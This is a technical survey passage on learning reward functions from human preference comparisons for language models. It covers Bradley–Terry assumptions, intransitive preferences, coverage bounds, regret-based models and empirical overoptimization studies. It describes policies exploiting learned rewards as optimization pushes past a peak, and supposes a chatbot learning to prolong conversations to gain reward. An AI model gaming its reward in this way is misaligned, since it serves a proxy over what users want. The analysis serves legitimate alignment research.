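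Random answers preserve the order too, but they can be very expensive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that a language model tosses a fair coin on a share $\alpha$ of comparisons and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry, so that

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(g),$$

where $g$ is the reward gap. With $\alpha=0.2$, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair turns a gap of 5 into 2.14 and a gap of 10 into 2.20. A developer who knew $\alpha$ could use the correct link function, but would still need far more data. Without coin tosses, choices at large gaps are almost free of noise, which cancels one of the two factors of $\kappa$ in the usual bounds. With them, the noise stays while the slope still vanishes:

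| Reward gap | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5, no coin tosses | The same with 20% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 88,000 | 270 million |

So if a judge sometimes answers at random, a better proof would not remove the second factor of $\kappa$. The same is true of careless human annotators.

The paper's full model also mixes several Bradley–Terry orderings, which, according to its title, predict language models' preferences better. If a single judge switches between orderings, its labels also have hidden context, so the result about Borda count applies to them.

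### When no reward exists

Pooling annotators' choices can also produce preferences that no reward function matches. Suppose a third of annotators rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that an individual's choices can be intransitive.

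They therefore drop the reward and work with a function $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that can take any values, provided that the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to one. The goal becomes the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If a Bradley–Terry reward exists, always giving the best response is such a policy. In general the winner may have to mix responses. Suppose C beats A 90% of the time, A beats B 60% and B beats C 70%:

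| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Share in the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 29% |
| B | 55% | 57% |
| C | 60% | 14% |

A Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks C first, but a policy that always writes C loses to B 70% of the time. Every policy wins exactly half the time against the mixture in the last column.

Ye and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players:

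$$J(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This game has a unique equilibrium policy $\pi^*$. Even when a reward exists, $\pi^*$ generally differs from the optimal policy under RLHF, because the game's objective uses win probability instead of log-odds. With log-odds, the game would reduce to ordinary RLHF.

For offline data, their algorithm fits $P$ by maximum likelihood and keeps every candidate whose predictions on the compared pairs are close to those of the fit. It then picks the policy with the best result against the worst combination of a rival policy and a remaining candidate. If the true preference function is in a finite class $\mathcal P$, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

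$$J(\pi^*,\pi^*)-\min_{\pi'}J(\hat\pi,\pi')\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound has no curvature constant because it measures the loss in win rates, without converting them into rewards. However, keeping the coverage coefficient $C$ small requires more of the data. $C$ compares errors in predicting how $\pi^*$ does against *every* possible rival with errors on the data, so good coverage of $\pi^*$ alone isn't enough to make it small.

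Huang and colleagues prove that some such strengthening is unavoidable, because no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability for general preferences. Suppose, for example, that annotators have compared only responses A and B, which are tied, and that a third, C, is too rare to appear in the data.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | C always wins | A wins 70% |
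| C against B | B wins 70% | C always wins |
| Von Neumann winner | Always B | Always A |

In both cases the winner makes up half the data, so its coverage coefficient is 2. But the data are the same in both cases, and a policy that always writes B loses to C every time in case 2. Whatever policy the learner picks, including any mixture of A, B and C, another policy beats it at least 58% of the time in one of the two cases.

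This can't happen with a Bradley–Terry reward, because A and B would have equal rewards and C would do equally well against both. Huang and colleagues show that a version of χPO in which the policy repeatedly plays against itself works under a local coverage condition. This condition is stronger than single-policy concentrability but much weaker than all-policy concentrability.

Online learning avoids the need for coverage in advance. In each of $T$ rounds, Ye and colleagues' second algorithm does three things.

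1. It fits $P$ to all the comparisons so far and computes the equilibrium policy.
2. It chooses a second policy whose result against the first is most uncertain.
3. It collects $m$ comparisons between responses from the two policies.

Theorem 2 sets $T$ to about twice the eluder coefficient $d$, a quantity related to the eluder dimension, and $m$ to $18T\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The total number of comparisons, $Tm$, is therefore of order $d^2\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, up to a factor logarithmic in $d$. At least one round then produces a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium, but the developer needs validation data to identify that round.

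The paper's experiment gives stronger evidence for using fresh data than for allowing general preferences. It started from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges responses. Offline DPO scored 9.3%, offline IPO 9.4%, and a practical version of the online algorithm 17.7%. IPO therefore barely differed from DPO on this benchmark, although it doesn't need a Bradley–Terry reward. On other prompts, the preference model that had supplied the training labels favoured IPO over DPO 59% of the time.

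### The shape of the curve

Even if a reward exists, the probability of a choice needn't be a logistic function of the reward gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model by assuming that the difference between two noisy scores follows a logistic distribution with scale 1. Changing the distribution has little effect except at large gaps. If the difference is instead normally distributed, with a spread chosen to match the logistic curve closely, Bradley–Terry estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.95 and a true gap of 5 as 6.4.

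The assumption that annotators are equally noisy on every prompt is more doubtful, because some prompts are harder to judge than others. If annotators are twice as noisy on medical questions, the fitted reward gaps between answers to those questions are half as large. The answers are still ranked correctly, but fine-tuning has the same effect on those prompts as if the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ were twice as high.

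Ye and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry can't capture complicated preferences, noting that reward models typically predict only about 70% of human choices. That figure alone is weak evidence, because under Bradley–Terry even the true reward would predict just 70% of choices if every reward gap were 0.85.

They also tested the form of the model more directly. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each response separately, and a pairwise model, which reads both responses together. Both used the same starting model and training data. The table gives both models' accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark.

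| Starting model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Pairwise | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bradley–Terry | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Pairwise | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The pairwise model has a clear advantage only in reasoning, which here means mathematics and coding. Cyclic preferences should be rarest there, since one answer is usually correct and the other isn't. The advantage more likely comes from seeing both answers together, which makes errors easier to spot. If so, the results support using pairwise models but don't show that people's preferences violate Bradley–Terry.

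### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

Theorems about trajectories assume that people compare them by adding up the rewards they see in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also consider where the behaviour leads. If one clip ends with a car speeding towards a wall and another shows a car scraping the wall and escaping, only the second car has lost any reward, but most people would prefer the second clip.

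Their alternative replaces total reward with regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best decisions:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total reward from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest after taking action $a$ there. The probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(\text{regret}(\tau_2)-\text{regret}(\tau_1))$.

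One study tested two models of human preference, one based on regret and the other on total reward, on people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid with known payoffs, then compared short stretches of driving. Over 1,812 answers from 50 people, the average log loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that people's actual answers were given a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Neither model predicted well, partly because some answers were ties, for which both models can at best give each option a 50% chance. Both models led to nearly optimal driving when all the data was used, but the regret model did so more often with smaller samples.

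Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both trajectories start in the same state, have no random transitions and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends after the answer.

In a longer conversation, an annotator may judge a reply partly by where it leads. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the usual training method can still be correct in this case. If people judge by regret, the fitted function estimates the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$, instead of a reward. Developers treat each reply as a separate decision and favour the one with the highest score, which is the correct way to use an advantage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the main method for language models follows whether people are assumed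 to judge by reward or by regret.

Adding up the fitted scores over a whole task can favour the wrong policy. Raising every step's reward by the same constant doesn't change comparisons of equally long stretches, but it can change which policy is best. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, adding 2 makes each step's reward 1, so the best policy never exits. A chatbot trained on total reward per conversation could similarly learn to prolong conversations. In 1,080 grid-world runs, using the fitted advantage as a reward changed performance in only 75. A rule based on whether the policy could gain by going round in circles correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of these.

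### The reward model, the data and the optimizer

Developers often train the whole reward model, including its features, as Liu and colleagues describe. This breaks the assumption of fixed features but doesn't by itself change what the fit converges to. The bounds then depend on the complexity of the whole class of reward models instead of the number of features.

If the class doesn't contain the true reward, the fit converges to the closest match on the compared pairs, and the remaining error never shrinks. Poor coverage can magnify it just as it magnifies sampling error. (A policy class that is too small does its own damage to DPO.)

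The guarantee for χPO assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, but many datasets violate this. The PRISM example compares an answer from Flan-T5-XXL with one from GPT-4, and Ye and colleagues say that responses typically come either from the starting model or from powerful closed models. Maximum likelihood doesn't require knowing the source of the responses, and FREEHAND allows any pair of distributions, so for those methods the main problem is worse coverage.

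The failure can be more serious for methods that penalize distance from the reference policy. If the reference policy writes a response half the time but the dataset never includes it, no comparison limits the error in its estimated reward, and the penalty does little to discourage it. Sampling new pairs from the reference policy solves this, but someone then has to judge them. For the offline methods, Ye and colleagues sampled pairs this way and labeled them with a preference model, which satisfied the assumption about coverage but may have violated the one about labels.

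Inexact training matters less for the reward fit than the theorems suggest. Their proofs require only that the fitted reward have at least as high a likelihood as the true one. A network large enough to memorize its labels easily meets this condition, though its greater complexity loosens the bound. If training stops before the condition is met, the shortfall in total log-likelihood adds to $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ in the bound. With a million candidate rewards, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 comparisons, an average shortfall of 0.001 per comparison makes the bound on the squared error about seven times as large.

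Inexact training is a bigger problem for FREEHAND and for the algorithms of Ye and colleagues. The guarantees for these methods require solving a problem in which one side maximizes and the other minimizes, and gradient training isn't guaranteed to solve it. In experiments, Ye and colleagues approximated the equilibrium with a version of IPO that trains on the policy's own samples. They used the best of four responses in place of the most uncertain rival, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover the model they trained.

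## How close do the bounds come to what is measured?

The bounds are far too large to predict how well a particular language model will perform. With realistic numbers, the linear bound is more than twice the largest possible error. The theory is better at predicting the direction of effects, such as what happens when a policy optimizes a learned reward too strongly, although experiments contradict some of its predictions and some of its main ones remain untested.

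### The linear bound with numbers in it

Take the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and 100,000 comparisons, slightly more than the summarization dataset TL;DR contains. Then $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.20. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues divides this by the smallest slope of the link function. If people agree at most 99% of the time on any pair, the largest reward gap is 4.6 and the slope there is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, so

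$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac dn}\approx\frac{0.202}{0.0099}\approx 20.$$

This bound on the typical error in a reward gap rules out no estimate in the class. All the gaps lie between −4.6 and 4.6, so no estimate in the class can be wrong by more than 9.2 anyway.

The lemma also has an unspecified constant, but the main problem remains even when every constant is known. Chen and colleagues, whose bound on a network's weights came up earlier, give every constant for the linear case. When the data vary in every direction, their formula bounds the error at 21 with 95% confidence. If most choices are close to even, the large-sample formula puts the typical error at about 0.40, a fiftieth of the bound. Most of the excess comes from applying the smallest slope to every comparison. The bound requires about 170 million comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.5, while the large-sample formula requires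 66,000.

A guarantee for the policy also includes a coverage factor. If fine-tuning makes every token of a 500-token response 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$, times as likely. If such responses are typical of the new policy, a guarantee that scales with the density ratio requires about $5\times10^{20}$ times as many comparisons as it would for the reference policy. With a ratio of 1.01 per token, the factor is only 145.

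Real policies move this far. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, and Song and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 69 for a DPO policy on summaries, which puts the coefficient at about $10^{30}$ or more. Best-of-N sampling moves the policy much less, with a coefficient of about $N/2$. For the best of 1,000 responses, a typical gap error of 0.40 means the fitted reward could overestimate the policy by about 6. Reducing that to 0.5 would take 160 times as many comparisons, which would be expensive but conceivable to collect. Linear coverage coefficients can be much smaller than density ratios, but only for fixed features.

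Developers can use these bounds to see which quantities matter and which kinds of responses their data lack, but not to decide how many labels to buy or to certify a finished model. Ranking two methods by their upper bounds is risky because the better method may have the looser bound. For example, the bound for the full ranking likelihood is worse by a factor of $K^2$, although the method is more efficient. Counterexamples and lower bounds avoid this problem, but they concern the worst case, which a given dataset may not resemble.

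### Does the theory get the directions right?

| Prediction | What experiments found |
|---|---|
| Pushing a learned reward too far lowers the true reward | Confirmed, mostly with a large reward model in place of people |
| DPO over-optimizes too, and IPO does so less | Confirmed on summaries |
| A KL penalty doesn't cure over-optimization | Supported, in a test that may depend on tuning |
| A chi-squared penalty limits it | Partly confirmed on summaries, where χPO degraded less than DPO |
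| Error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ | Not tested directly, though more data does help |
| Reward models with more features need more comparisons | Contradicted, if one counts features by model size |
| High accuracy on test pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy | Confirmed |
| Exact training would rank most pairs correctly | Trained models fall far short |
| Comparisons with weak opponents cost exponentially more as gaps grow | Rate not tested, though the SE-POPO ablation points the right way |
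| Fitting a simple reward first beats fitting the policy directly | Supported on summaries, with other explanations still open |
| Coverage coefficients determine the loss | Not tested quantitatively |

### Over-optimization curves

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the annotator. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against them, and scored the results with the large model, whose score they called the gold reward. Writing $D$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold reward followed

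$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=D(\alpha-\beta' D),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=D(\alpha-\beta'\log D),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $D=\alpha/(2\beta')$, the second at $D=e^{\alpha/\beta'-1}$. The best-of-N formula passed a real test, because the researchers chose it from data up to $N=1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$.

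Gao and colleagues also show that noise alone needn't produce the fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, choosing responses with a higher learned reward still raises the expected true reward. They suspect that the learned reward's errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. This agrees with coverage theory, although the curves don't measure coverage.

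Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty in reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping. This fits the proof by Huang and colleagues that a KL penalty is a poor safeguard, but Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump for methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With weak penalties, the policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO over-optimized less than the other two methods, and it hardly over-optimized at all at 6.9 billion parameters.

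SLiC did about as badly as DPO, which is hard to explain by infinite gaps, because SLiC's loss is zero once a pair's gap passes a fixed margin and minimizing it doesn't require widening the gap further. Perhaps the difference is that IPO, unlike SLiC, penalizes gaps that overshoot the target. The experiments also complicate the explanation based on preferred responses losing probability, since win rates at first improved as those responses became less likely, and fell only later.

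### More data and larger reward models

Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as a single pass.

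Larger models needed no more comparisons than smaller ones to start learning, and they learned faster afterwards. The linear bound implies that they should need more, if its number of features is taken to be the width of the network. Width is evidently a poor measure of what a pretrained model still has to learn. A larger model may also be able to represent the true reward more closely, an advantage that a bound assuming realizability does not account for.

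Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

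The formula comes from a theorem about choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any policy's gain over the base policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, which is 37% more for 500 times the data.

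But the theorem's assumptions don't match the experiment. If rewards are independent, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, so the gain on fresh responses should be zero. The experiment measured gains only on fresh responses to new prompts. The good fit is therefore much stronger evidence for the curve than for its derivation.

Aouad and colleagues compared their curve with $\log M$, $\sqrt M$ and $M$, none of which levels off. The usual bounds suggest a different alternative, $a-b/\sqrt M$, in which the shortfall from a ceiling shrinks at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. If the peak followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ exactly, this alternative would explain about 89% of the variation across their ten spaced sample sizes, so slower improvement probably fits the data better. A shortfall proportional to $M^{-0.1}$, closer to the slow rates for smooth rewards with many inputs, would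 be almost indistinguishable from their curve. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues used human labels for these fits, so it isn't clear that the same curve holds for people's choices.

### Does an accurate reward model train a better policy?

Two reward models with similar benchmark scores can have opposite effects on a policy trained with them. *R-Align* (2026) used two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, both language models acting as judges, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, while its average score collapsed with RRM-32B. This is strong evidence that benchmark accuracy can mislead, though one pair doesn't show how often it does.

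*RewardBench 2* suggests that a more accurate reward model improves the policy only up to a point. Benchmark scores roughly predicted policy quality among weak reward models, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies did much worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than the policy, as one would expect from poor coverage. As mentioned earlier, performance also drops when the two models have different base models, but data coverage alone doesn't explain that drop.

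Another cause is the slow training that Razin and colleagues proved for reward models that barely separate the policy's likely responses. They measure the separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between two responses that the policy writes. Their Theorem 1 shows that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

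$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Shrinking all the gaps 100-fold cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000 and raises this lower limit about 22-fold. Developers usually normalize the scale of rewards, so the practical danger is a reward model whose large gaps all involve responses that the policy rarely produces.

Their Theorem 2 shows that, for policies that give each response its own logit, a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. For example, a reward model might score the best of 1,000 responses far above the rest but reverse the order of all the others. It would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet it would still push the policy towards the best response. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward could even work better than training on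 the true reward, if the learned one had higher variance.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) introduces accuracy measures that weight each wrong ranking by its expected harm to policy-gradient training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually correlated with the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Direct methods have the same problem. In the summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the accuracy of the reward implied by a DPO or SLiC policy had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak relation that disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

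### Tuned models still rank many pairs wrongly

One can also test the policy's own ranking, by checking whether it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. If a share $q$ of people prefer the first response, the exact optimum of DPO or RLHF multiplies the reference policy's odds in its favour by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $q=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is a factor of about a million, enough to reverse most of the reference policy's mistakes.

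Trained models fall far short of this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports ranking accuracies below 60% for most of the tuned models it tests. On one validation set, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored 53% or 54% after a correction for response length. The exact optimum would have scored between 73% and 98% (median over penalty strengths). The paper attributes the gap to the DPO objective, which in practice rarely corrects rankings that the reference policy gets wrong.

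Part of the shortfall also arises because the calculation for the optimum uses people's preferences on the test pairs themselves, while the models had to generalize to those pairs. A policy can rank a pair incorrectly even when its implied reward ranks it correctly. If training raises the preferred response's odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the implied reward is higher for that response, but the policy is still more likely to produce the other one.

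Early in training, while the policy is close to the reference policy, ranking accuracy and win rate rise and fall together. Once the policy has moved too far from the reference, they move in opposite directions, so ranking accuracy can improve while the responses get worse.
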